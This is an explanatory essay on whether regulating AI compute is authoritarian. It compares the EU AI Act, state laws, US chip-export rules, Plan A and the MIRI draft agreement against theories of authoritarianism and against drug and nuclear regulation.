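# Is regulating advanced AI compute authoritarian? A comparison with how other technologies are regulated

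## What counts as regulating AI compute, and what counts as authoritarian?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, together with the chips and data centers that supply it. Several governments already restrict who may buy the most powerful AI chips, and some writers want much stricter rules. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios about advanced AI, released Plan A, a proposal for a US-China agreement that would track AI chips and limit the pace of AI development. Scott Alexander reports in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) that critics called the plan a "global panopticon", after the prison that Jeremy Bentham designed so that one unseen guard could watch every inmate. He thinks rules for chip factories and data centers are ordinary industrial regulation and leave nearly everyone else alone.

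The dispute is hard to settle in those terms because "compute regulation" covers everything from reporting requirements to the remote shutdown of chips, and "authoritarian" has at least three meanings in political theory. The same rule can be authoritarian under one meaning but not under another.

### What compute is, and why governments can regulate it

An AI chip is a processor built for AI work in data centers. The usual example is Nvidia's H100, which Alexander prices at $40,000. The term excludes the different and much weaker chips in phones and laptops. Since AI chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same computing power.

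Developers use compute for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. A single training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but inference takes most of the total because there are so many answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of inference's share from Nvidia (80 to 90 percent) and Amazon's cloud business (90 percent), both several years old. The distinction matters to the question of authoritarianism because a rule on inference affects ordinary people much more directly than a rule on training. Only a small number of organizations train large models, whereas anybody who asks a chatbot for a recipe uses inference.

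The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, each called a FLOP. Lawmakers can set a compute threshold, a number of operations above which legal duties begin. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its main threshold at 10^26 operations. It also required companies to report any computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that speed would need about eleven and a half days at full speed to reach the training threshold, and longer in practice.

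Most regulation targets harmful uses of a product. Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen researchers of whom five worked at OpenAI, justify targeting compute as well by arguing that policing use alone would come too late for the worst risks. Running one copy of a finished model takes fairly little compute. Once a model has been published or stolen, copies can run on machines that no regulator knows about, and the people running them may be criminals or hostile states who don't much care about penalties. During training, a dangerous model is still in one place and still needs a very large machine.

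"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" argues that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it can be detected and measured, access to it can be denied, and a few companies dominate its supply chain.

Large AI supercomputers are detectable because of their size. One has tens of thousands of chips, fills a building that may cover several football fields, and can draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. But a satellite image of the building doesn't show what the chips are computing. To learn that, a government needs the data center's owner to monitor its customers and report on them, and Sastry and colleagues concede that this raises privacy concerns. Some owners might also build underground, though the researchers knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way.

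Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. No one can restrict data or algorithms this way once they are public, because anyone can copy them. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because some specialized models do impressive things with little compute and better algorithms keep raising what a given amount can achieve. A threshold that catches the right models this year will probably catch the wrong ones later unless someone revises it.

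A few companies dominated the supply chain for advanced AI chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, made all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC depends on to print the circuits. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center AI chips. These shares may have changed since.

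All four properties would be as useful to a bad government as to a good one. If officials can find a resource, measure it, withhold it and cut off its supply at a handful of factories, they can do so to prevent an accident or to keep a rival from competing. Sastry and colleagues list the centralization of power among the risks of the approach they recommend studying, so the more careful supporters and the critics agree that the risk exists. They still disagree about how much power a given measure would give the government.

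### The kinds of measure

"Compute rules" is a convenient umbrella for any legal duty, limit or technical control on AI chips, data centers or large training runs. Arranged roughly by how far they reach, the main kinds are these:

- Reporting: a company tells the government that it owns a large cluster or plans a training run above a compute threshold.
- Know-your-customer rules: a chip seller or cloud provider has to establish who its customers are, as banks must.
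- Licensing and inspection: a company needs permission to make, buy or use large amounts of compute, and has to let inspectors in.
- Caps on training: the law forbids training runs above a certain size, or engineers limit how many chips anyone can link together.
- Shut-off mechanisms: an authority holds a technical means of stopping chips from working at a distance.
- Limits on research: the state restricts what people may study or publish about building AI.

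Sastry and colleagues discuss versions of every measure listed here except the limits on research, but they disagree among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable. The measures are only roughly ordered by reach, since a reporting duty that covered every rented chip would reach further than a license for the five largest data centers.

The kinds also overlap. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024), a critic's account, describes controls that would let a third party monitor the kind and level of a chip's use and modify that use. With such a design, a government that asked only for the ability to shut chips off would also be able to monitor their use.

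Limits on research are not compute rules, since they involve no hardware, but they belong in the dispute because compute thresholds may lead to them. If researchers keep finding ways to do more with less compute, a cap on training compute becomes less effective, and a government determined to keep the cap has a motive to restrict the research too. That step would violate a limit that advocates of compute governance themselves accept. Sastry and colleagues say that privacy and freedom of thought and association rightly limit how far a state may govern talent. An important question in judging the stricter proposals is whether hardware rules can stay effective without restrictions on research.

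### Three senses of "authoritarian"

"Regulating AI compute" could describe very different measures. One hypothetical example is a register of large data centers, set up by a published law, with a right of appeal to the courts. Another is a switch that lets a minister stop any AI chip in the country without giving reasons.

In political science, "authoritarian" most often describes a type of regime. Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan, in *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*, start from the definition Linz published in 1964 in an article on Franco's Spain. Linz wanted a category between democracy and totalitarianism, and described political systems with "limited, not responsible, political pluralism", in which some independent groups survive but the rulers do not answer to the public. Such regimes lack an elaborate guiding ideology and seldom mobilize the masses. A leader or small group holds power within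 limits that are formally vague but fairly predictable in practice.

By this standard neither the register nor the switch is authoritarian, because no single rule is a regime. A democracy that installed the switch would still be a democracy, and China would remain a one-party state if it abolished all its chip rules. The standard is too coarse for judging individual measures, and even for judging countries. Linz and Stepan calculate that the old three-way scheme would classify 116 of 125 countries without a stable democracy in the decade to 1987 as "authoritarian". But they also count independent organizations in the economy and in society among the things that sustain a democracy. If newspapers, universities and businesses all came to need AI to function, and one office decided who got the compute for it, they would lose some of that independence, even with elections intact.

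The political scientist Marlies Glasius (2018), in *What authoritarianism is … and is not*, looks at practices instead of regimes. She starts with accountability, which requires those in power to explain their actions to a forum such as a parliament, a court or the press. The forum can question and judge those actions, and consequences may follow. An authoritarian practice is an organized pattern of actions that sabotages accountability by keeping information from the people under an actor's control or by disabling their voice. It can happen inside a democracy. One of her cases is the CIA's secret detention and interrogation program from 2002 to 2008, which an elected president's administration hid even from members of the congressional intelligence committees.

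Glasius excludes some conduct from her definition of authoritarian practices. An agency that is hard to hold to account only because it is understaffed or badly designed isn't sabotaging accountability. Secrecy can be legitimate if the procedure for deciding what stays secret is public. She uses a separate term, illiberal practices, for patterns of action that infringe a person's autonomy and dignity, including the right to privacy. Rodrigo Duterte's endorsement of killing drug users in the Philippines was extremely illiberal, but he did it openly and many voters approved.

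Glasius and Michaelsen (2018), in *Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere*, apply the distinction to surveillance, using the US National Security Agency's mass data collection as their main case. They call arbitrary surveillance illiberal, and sustained secrecy or disinformation about it authoritarian. They accept that governments may know a good deal about people, but they want stricter procedures for information that could do more harm. For eavesdropping on private messages, they want a warrant that names the person, the purpose, the means and the time limit. Mass surveillance of private communications fails their test regardless of how it is authorized.

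The register is not authoritarian by Glasius's definition. The companies on it may find it a nuisance, but parliament can ask what officials do with it and a court can overrule them. The minister's switch becomes an authoritarian practice if officials habitually hide when they use it, or habitually use it on companies that serve the opposition. The "panopticon" complaint is mostly about illiberal practice, specifically being watched. A compute rule can be invasive even if the officials who run it are fully accountable, so showing that nobody is being watched doesn't settle whether officials are accountable.

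This sense is hard to apply to most of the stricter proposals because it depends on how officials behave, and those proposals haven't been put into practice yet. The text of a bill may be enough to show that it is authoritarian, for instance if it forbids appeals or bars companies from discussing the orders they receive. Otherwise an assessor has to predict what officials will do.

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a way to judge a power before anyone has used it. He writes in the republican tradition, which goes back to Rome and is unrelated to the American party. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Republicanism* (2003), freedom is the absence of domination, and a person is dominated when someone else can interfere in their life more or less at will and with impunity. The slave of a kindly master is therefore still unfree, even if the master never interferes. The current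 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also called *Republicanism*, quotes Joseph Priestley's 1769 argument that if Parliament could compel the American colonists to pay one penny, it could compel them to pay their last.

The minister's switch clearly fails this test because it lets ministers dominate the owners of the chips, and everyone who depends on them, from the day it works, even if no minister ever uses it. The same hardware might pass if a statute set out when officials could use it, a judge had to approve each use and the owner could appeal. Discretion alone would not make it fail. The current entry gives the Federal Reserve as an example of a body with wide discretion that need not reduce anyone's freedom, so long as it is held accountable for pursuing the goals Congress gave it.

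Republican political theorists disagree about what it takes to control a power. On a procedural view, it is enough to have effective rules that are known to everyone concerned. On a democratic view, the people affected must themselves control the power, directly or indirectly. The difference matters here because Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips covered by the agreement. A well-drafted treaty could perhaps satisfy the procedural view, but it is hard to see how it could satisfy the democratic one, because Americans have no vote in China and people in third countries have no vote in either country.

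Pettit's word is "domination", and calling every instance of it authoritarian would be a stretch, since his examples include employers, spouses and local bullies. Some philosophers also doubt that the idea adds anything. They think the likelihood of interference is what matters, and that "domination" is an obscure name for a lack of security against it. If they are right, an unused switch is worrying only to the extent that someone is likely to misuse it. Another objection is that a community could regulate life down to the smallest detail with perfectly non-arbitrary rules. Hardly anyone would want to live there, even though nobody would have a master, which suggests that the burden of a rule also matters.

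On the republican view, leaving compute unregulated can also threaten freedom. Republicans have always wanted the state to protect people from private power, as well as wanting limits on the state's own power. A company that controlled most of the world's AI chips and could cut off any customer at will would dominate those customers in the same way the minister does.

### Five questions to ask of any compute rule

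Glasius's sense is the easiest of the three to apply to a single measure, and Pettit's helps identify the danger in powers that nobody has abused yet. These two senses, together with the concern that a rule may simply be too burdensome, suggest five questions.

1. Whom does the measure reach? The answer might be a dozen chipmakers and cloud companies, every business that rents a server, or everyone with a laptop. It can also change over time, if chips get better and the legal definition stays put.

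2. What can officials see? A list of buildings and owners tells them little about private life. A record of who ran which computation tells them more, and the text of people's conversations with a chatbot would tell them most of what a police state could want to know. By Glasius and Michaelsen's reasoning the safeguards should tighten at each step.

3. Who decides, and can the decision be challenged? This is accountability in Glasius's sense, and Pettit has a similar list of requirements, among them general laws in place of case-by-case commands, courts separate from the executive, and public reasons that people can contest. A rule that names the deciding official but no place to appeal does badly here.

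4. Can the power be turned to other ends? Supporters of Plan A take this seriously. Alexander himself worries that a less idealistic government could enact the parts that concentrate power and skip the parts meant to spread it. In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the plan, one participant granted that the two countries could begin with it and then switch to a "worse, more authoritarian version", for example one without zero data retention, the promise by AI providers not to store users' requests and the answers.

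5. Can it be undone? A legislature can repeal a reporting duty in an afternoon, although the files will still exist. A shut-off mechanism built into millions of chips stays in the racks until their owners replace them, and leaving a treaty may frighten the other party into a race. Alexander wants governments to begin with low-risk, reversible steps and to hold the decisive ones back until the danger is plainer, which makes it important to know which of the measures are in fact reversible.

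## What rules on AI compute exist, and what do stricter proposals add?

As of late 2026, governments regulate AI compute in two largely separate ways. The European Union and some American states use the size of a training run to decide which AI developers must manage risks and report on them. The US government restricts the sale of AI chips to China and some other countries. None of these laws limits how many AI chips a company may own in its own country, or how large a model it may train. Stricter proposals would add such limits, along with the registers and inspections needed to enforce them.

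### Laws that apply above a compute threshold

The EU AI Act of 2024 has a lower threshold than its American counterparts. If a developer uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", roughly a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission after it crosses the threshold or learns that it will. It can argue that its model doesn't pose this risk, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold that it considers a systemic risk.

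Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They must also keep technical documentation, including the compute and energy used in training, and give it to the Commission on request. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to withdraw the model from the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

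The Commission's power to order a model withdrawn from the European market is serious, but it doesn't extend to the machines that trained the model. The Commission can't order a data center to stop work, and it doesn't need to know who owns which chips.

Developers usually estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. Meta, for example, trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the European threshold but under the 10^26 that American lawmakers have preferred.

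The American figure comes from the Biden executive order, which required developers above the threshold to tell the federal government about their training plans, security and safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. The requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order, but state legislatures then adopted the same figure.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per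 violation, and the developer can contest the claim in court.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law, with the same 10^26 threshold and a focus on large developers. It gives these developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

These laws apply to a small number of companies and give officials a good deal of information about models but none about the people who use them. They also rely on developers to count their own FLOP honestly, since the authorities have no register of AI chips to check the totals against. Self-reporting is tolerable when exceeding a compute threshold only brings more paperwork, but it would be much less so under a ban on large training runs, which would give developers a strong reason to hide them. The stricter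 proposals therefore all begin with finding the chips.

### What the US demands of chip exporters

Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has required a license to export the most powerful AI chips to China. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended licensing to most of the world and capped how much computing power many countries could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

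In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander uses a later export rule to argue that Plan A would not be very new. He lists five controls on chipmakers and says the Trump administration "quietly enacted all of them this January". The controls are bank-style checks on their customers, similar checks by those customers on their own customers, promises about who gets the resulting models, proof of physical security, and testing by an independent laboratory. As far as he knows, none of the people who called Plan A a threat to freedom had objected to them.

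The rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026. It is considerably narrower than Alexander's list suggests, because it binds only companies that want to export certain chips from the United States to China or Macau. The bureau, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, used to presume that it would refuse applications to export these chips. It now considers them case by case if the exporter meets a set of conditions, and still presumes refusal otherwise. The rule therefore loosens an earlier restriction, and its conditions don't apply to a company that sells the same chips to a data center in Ohio.

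The adoption was also fairly public. President Trump had announced on December 8, 2025 that he would allow these sales in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' briefings. The Bureau of Industry and Security also issued a press release in which Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry.

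To qualify, a chip must have a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is roughly the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so it remains subject to the presumption of refusal.

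Alexander is mostly right about customer checks. The exporter has to obtain a description of the final recipient's know-your-customer procedures and pass it to the bureau. These procedures are meant to stop military users, weapons programs and blacklisted organizations from using the chips over the internet. The exporter must also list any intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent company is. Requiring names two steps down the supply chain goes further than many people would expect of a trade rule.

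Alexander is less exact about the rest. Where a recipient rents out computing power, the exporter has to verify that the recipient won't transfer models trained on the chips to users the license doesn't name, or without the bureau's authorization. Alexander understates this as a duty to inform the government. He overstates the requirement on physical security, since the exporter must describe the recipient's security but not that of the recipient's customers. He is right that an American laboratory with no stake in the sale must review every shipment before it leaves the country, but the laboratory may test a representative sample that it picks itself rather than "all chips".

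Some of the conditions missing from his list have little to do with security. Exporters must show that sales to China won't delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from American buyers. For any given chip, the total processing performance they export to China and Macau can't exceed half of what they have shipped to customers in the United States.

Alexander calls these conditions "a substantial fraction of the way" to Plan A's chip rules. That seems too strong. The January rule includes no register of chip factories or domestic data centers and no way to stop a chip remotely, and the bureau expected it to produce only about 100 more license applications a year. Someone could also consistently accept conditions on sales to a rival state and object to similar rules at home. The rule does show that the US government is willing to ask who uses a chip, what they train on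 it and where the resulting model goes, and that it can do so without much public alarm when the users are foreign.

The procedure raises some concern about arbitrary power. The bureau issued the rule without inviting public comment, as export control law permits. It can also revoke a testing laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason", and exporters that used the laboratory then have to find another. The rule's text is public and any one revocation would probably do little damage, but the same clause would be more worrying in a law about who may run a data center.

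Congress has also considered requiring ways to track chips after export. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to deal with smuggling. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require a way to verify the location of controlled AI chips before export. Exporters would have to tell the department if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. The bill also calls for a study of further security mechanisms. A location check is much less powerful than a shut-off mechanism because it shows officials where a chip is without stopping it, but both require a communication channel between the chip and some authority.

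### Plan A: joint control by the United States and China

Plan A would turn scattered duties of this kind into a single system covering nearly every AI chip in the world. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the plan as a recommendation and not a prediction. It is written as a story in which the American and Chinese governments intervene around the end of the 2020s, delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that superintelligence is probably only a few years away and that none of the default paths to it are safe. Readers who disagree will find most of the plan disproportionate.

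Alexander describes the basic mechanism in *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He isn't neutral, since some of his writing went into the plan, but he also says where he doubts it. Under the plan, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They tell the few companies that design and manufacture AI chips to ship only to licensed customers, and send auditors to the factories to check. Next they locate existing chips by finding the large data centers and tracing other chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Finally, the governments move the chips into licensed data centers, and each country's auditors can inspect the centers in the other country.

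The auditors would rely on equipment that monitors what a data center is doing. This equipment isn't finished, and Alexander thinks getting it ready would take one or two years.

His list of the resulting duties is fairly short. Chip factories, chip buyers and data centers must all register with the government and submit to inspections. Buyers need further permission to resell. Data centers must be very secure against cyberattack. Any data center that trains AI must enter basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database, and it must be possible to prove that the center is running the code it claims to run. Eventually the chips would carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China stop them at any time. If the software isn't ready when the agreement begins, the governments would use cruder shut-off mechanisms in the meantime.

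According to *Executive summary*, an unofficial summary that quotes the plan at length, the first effect on AI developers would be a temporary worldwide halt to all new training runs, a more drastic step than an inspection. The halt would probably rely on checks that let data centers run finished models but not train new ones. After long negotiations, training would resume under a cap on capabilities that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most gifted humans, they would pause again and spend years working out how to make stronger AI safe.

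The plan also includes a physical way to stop the chips. In its scenario, China's new data centers are in Canada and America's are in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other side's army. If the deal collapsed, America and Canada would move to seize the Chinese data centers, and China would destroy its own chips rather than lose them. The plan calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", after the nuclear doctrine. It is meant to prevent either country from leaving the agreement and racing ahead with the data centers it built while the agreement was in force.

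The least familiar part of the plan is "total research transparency", an agreement to "let each other see all the AI research." Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes what this would cover. Roughly, everybody could see whatever an AI company's own researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and could run any experiment they can. The models' weights and customers' data would stay protected.

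The METR author likes the idea because outside scientists could look for problems without guessing in advance which documents to request, and checking compliance would become almost trivial. But the author doubts it will happen, because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. A more limited system of independent audits seems more likely.

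Transparency under Plan A would also let governments restrict research. The plan doesn't begin with a list of forbidden topics, but once the governments can see the research, they will discuss anything they dislike and "perhaps agree to ban it". The plan contains very little about how the parties would settle a disagreement. In one episode of the scenario, a training practice is banned because a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, considers it unsafe. Plan A provides no court or tribunal where a company could appeal such a decision.

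Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but leave existing ones alone. *Executive summary* gives two main reasons. Secret projects could use published models to speed up their own research, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. In exchange, companies would have to publish their algorithms, so that others with enough compute could build something comparable. Alexander fears that a government might skip the parts of the plan that spread power, including this duty to publish.

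The plan's controls would work only for a limited time, partly because inspectors would miss 1.5 percent of chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country that hid that many and used them to develop AI in secret would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better chips and algorithms would also weaken the controls, because a model that needs a giant data center today may eventually need only the hardware of a university department. Alexander concedes in Astral Codex Ten that stopping this trend completely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown in economic growth. The plan aims to solve the safety problem before either danger becomes acute. If safety research took twice as long as the plan's designers hope, governments would have to either let the controls fail or extend them to AI research and ordinary hardware.

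### The MIRI draft agreement and the eight-chip limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, proposes restricting research from the start. Its November 2025 draft of an international agreement would also have the United States and China lead a coalition of states. The coalition would halt dangerous AI progress until it could continue safely, rather than guide development at a controlled pace. People would keep access to existing, safe applications.

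The draft would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any additional training of an existing model above 10^23. Developers could train with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if they reported the run in advance and accepted monitoring. The upper limit is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. More importantly, exceeding it would be illegal, while a developer that crosses the European threshold must notify the Commission. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, took almost forty times as much compute to train as the draft would allow.

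To enforce this, the coalition would monitor every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. One H100 performs nearly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Sixteen of them running at full speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10^24, and longer in practice. An unmonitored cluster just under the limit could therefore do a reportable run unnoticed but would have trouble completing a forbidden one, which helps explain why the limit is so low.

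That calculation holds only as long as 10^24 FLOP of training produces roughly the same capability. The draft would therefore prohibit research that advances AI toward superintelligence, such as work on better training algorithms, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as methods for training large models on scattered or consumer hardware. States would have to write the prohibition into their own law and allow compliance checks, including interviews with researchers.

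The MIRI draft restricts research as well as hardware, evidently because its designers concluded that hardware limits couldn't stay effective alone. This makes it more candid than a proposal that mentions only chips, but also much more intrusive. A physicist who needs permission to buy uranium can still think about fission and publish a paper on it, whereas under the draft a computer scientist who owns no AI chips could break the law with a sufficiently good idea about efficiency. Sastry and colleagues' view that freedom of thought limits how far a state may govern talent applies directly to this part of the agreement.

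Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, propose an even lower monitoring limit in connection with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People could have about eight H100-class chips without international monitoring. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to have calculated this number. They argue that governments should set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute would be enough to build something fatal.

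Eight H100s would cost $320,000 at Alexander's price of $40,000 each. Almost nobody has anywhere near that many at home, but a university laboratory or a medium-sized company could easily exceed the limit. An owner could legally keep a ninth chip under supervision. The proposal would still reverse the current presumption in Europe and America, where owners of AI chips don't have to account for them to an international authority.

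The table compares the measures as of October 2026. For the bill and the three proposals, it lists what the designers call for.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What they must disclose | Who enforces it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Notice of the model, serious incidents and, on request, technical documents including training compute | European Commission | In force, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
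| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Reports on new models and critical incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | State attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Safety framework, and incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Law, effective January 2027 |
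| US chip-sale conditions of January 2026 | Exporters seeking case-by-case review of certain chip sales to China or Macau | Recipient's customer checks and security, certain remote users, sales figures, laboratory results | Bureau of Industry and Security | In force since January 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Exporters of controlled AI chips | Evidence that a chip has moved, or that someone has diverted or tampered with it | Commerce Department | Bill, introduced May 2025 |
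| Plan A | Chip factories, chip buyers, data centers and AI developers | Location of chips, size of training runs, proof of the code in use, nearly all AI research | United States and China, through joint audits and an eventual shut-off mechanism | Proposed July 2026 |
| MIRI draft agreement | Owners of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, developers and AI researchers | Location and use of chips, and plans for training runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Member states and an international technical body | Proposed November 2025 |
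| Eight-chip limit | Anyone with more than about eight H100-class chips | Possession and use of the chips | An international authority | Proposed 2025 |

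## Is it like regulating drugs, nuclear material or banks?

Governments already license drug factories, inspect nuclear and chemical plants, and require banks to report on their customers. The democracies that adopted these rules are still democracies, which supporters of compute rules take as evidence that registers and inspections for AI chips would be fairly harmless too. The comparison is strong for registers and factory inspections but much weaker for caps and shut-off mechanisms. Officials in all four fields also have a worse record than supporters usually admit.

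### The argument from precedent

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander starts with a story he heard but can no longer trace. A Washington insider would suggest an obvious way to regulate some technology, and people from Silicon Valley would reply that only a world dictatorship could enforce it. The insider would then have to tell them that the government had regulated eggs or milk the same way for fifty years.

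Alexander separates a rule's direct drawbacks from the indirect ones that come from enforcing it. If the government bans cocaine, the direct drawback is that people who enjoy cocaine can't get it. Enforcing the ban can also enlarge the state's powers or provoke dangerous kinds of evasion. For cocaine, he lists no-knock police raids, stop-and-frisk searches, drug-sniffing dogs at airports, Mexican cartels and Colombian paramilitaries.

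He expects Plan A's chip rules to directly raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent, though he says he doesn't know. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 percent a year, so that decline would offset a 5 percent rise in about two months. His estimate covers only the paperwork. Plan A would also temporarily halt training and cap capabilities, which would probably burden users of AI far more than higher chip prices.

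Critics who talk about a panopticon mostly mean the indirect harm, which Alexander addresses by comparing chips to Xanax, a common anti-anxiety drug. Xanax factories and the pharmacies that buy from them must register with the government and accept inspections, and the pharmacies must also keep their stock secure. Plan A would treat chip factories, chip buyers and data centers in much the same way. Since the rules on Xanax haven't produced a police state, Alexander infers that chip rules wouldn't either, unless someone can explain why chips are different. He calls this a prior, a starting assumption that evidence can overturn.

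Alexander guesses that the rules would move chip making from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries, ranked by how annoying they are to work in. A footnote gives the estimates behind this: his own (40th to 75th), one from a chip expert he consulted (20th to 95th), and one from Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable (60th to 97th). None is a measurement, and they differ by 40 points even on how burdensome the industry is today. The ranking also leaves out power over anyone outside the industry. Nvidia might find a rule trivial to follow even if it gave a minister control over Nvidia's customers.

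Other supporters prefer weapons as the precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to their book (*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*) that banning one more technology would not lead to totalitarianism, just as nuclear arms treaties did not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips with fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Its proposal, which is narrower than Plan A, is that governments should know where high-end chips are and keep them from terrorists and small rogue states.

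An argument like this depends heavily on who picks the precedents. Alexander chose Xanax as his model for chips and used cocaine only to illustrate indirect costs, but an opponent could just as easily choose cocaine as the model. A list of rules that turned out well shows that regulation can coexist with freedom, which few critics deny, but not how often regulation goes badly. The full record of each system is more useful evidence, including whom officials ended up watching, how they misused their powers and what stopped them.

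### Controlled medicines

The United States regulates Xanax under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. *United States Department of Justice v. Michelle Ricco Jonas*, a 2022 decision by the First Circuit federal appeals court, describes a closed system in which nobody may make, distribute or possess a controlled substance unless the Act allows it. Manufacturers, doctors and pharmacies register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), guard their stocks and keep records. The DEA also sets production quotas.

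The industrial side of this system works fairly quietly, as Alexander says, and a month's supply of Xanax costs $14. But the same statute is the legal basis of the federal drug war that he cites as a warning. Compute rules could resemble either side, depending mostly on what they prohibit. Advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories, while cocaine has many hidden suppliers and millions of willing buyers, so a rule that binds the chip factories is unlikely to lead to raids on people's homes. The proposed limit of eight unmonitored chips is more like drug law because it would restrict possession.

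Alexander also claims that "most people who weren't Xanax factories weren't affected in any way", which doesn't fit his own account. He says that pharmacies enter each sale in a database open to every doctor in the state, and that doctors and patients put up with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages. Production quotas aren't always to blame for the shortages. An Adderall shortage began in 2022, but federal agencies said that manufacturers used only about 70 percent of their quota for amphetamine drugs that year. Still, patients go without when officials or companies misjudge the quantity, and AI users would be in the same position under a cap on compute.

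New York built one of the earlier prescription databases under a 1972 law. Doctors had to write prescriptions for the most dangerous legal drugs on a triplicate form, and one copy went to the state health department with the patient's name, address and age. Patients and doctors sued, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), largely because of its safeguards. Staff locked the forms in a vault, destroyed them after five years, and ran the computer offline so that nobody outside the room could read the data. Seventeen employees had access to the files, and 24 investigators could follow up suspicious cases. About 100,000 forms arrived each month, but officials used the computerized data in only two investigations of patients in the first 20 months.

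The database frightened some patients. One child came off his medication because his parents feared that the state's files would mark him as an addict, and one adult began getting his drugs in another state. The justices accepted that such fears had discouraged some treatment but didn't think this made the law unconstitutional. They left open whether a system with weaker safeguards would be constitutional. Justice Brennan, who agreed with the result, warned that central computer storage greatly increased the potential for abuse and might one day need to be limited.

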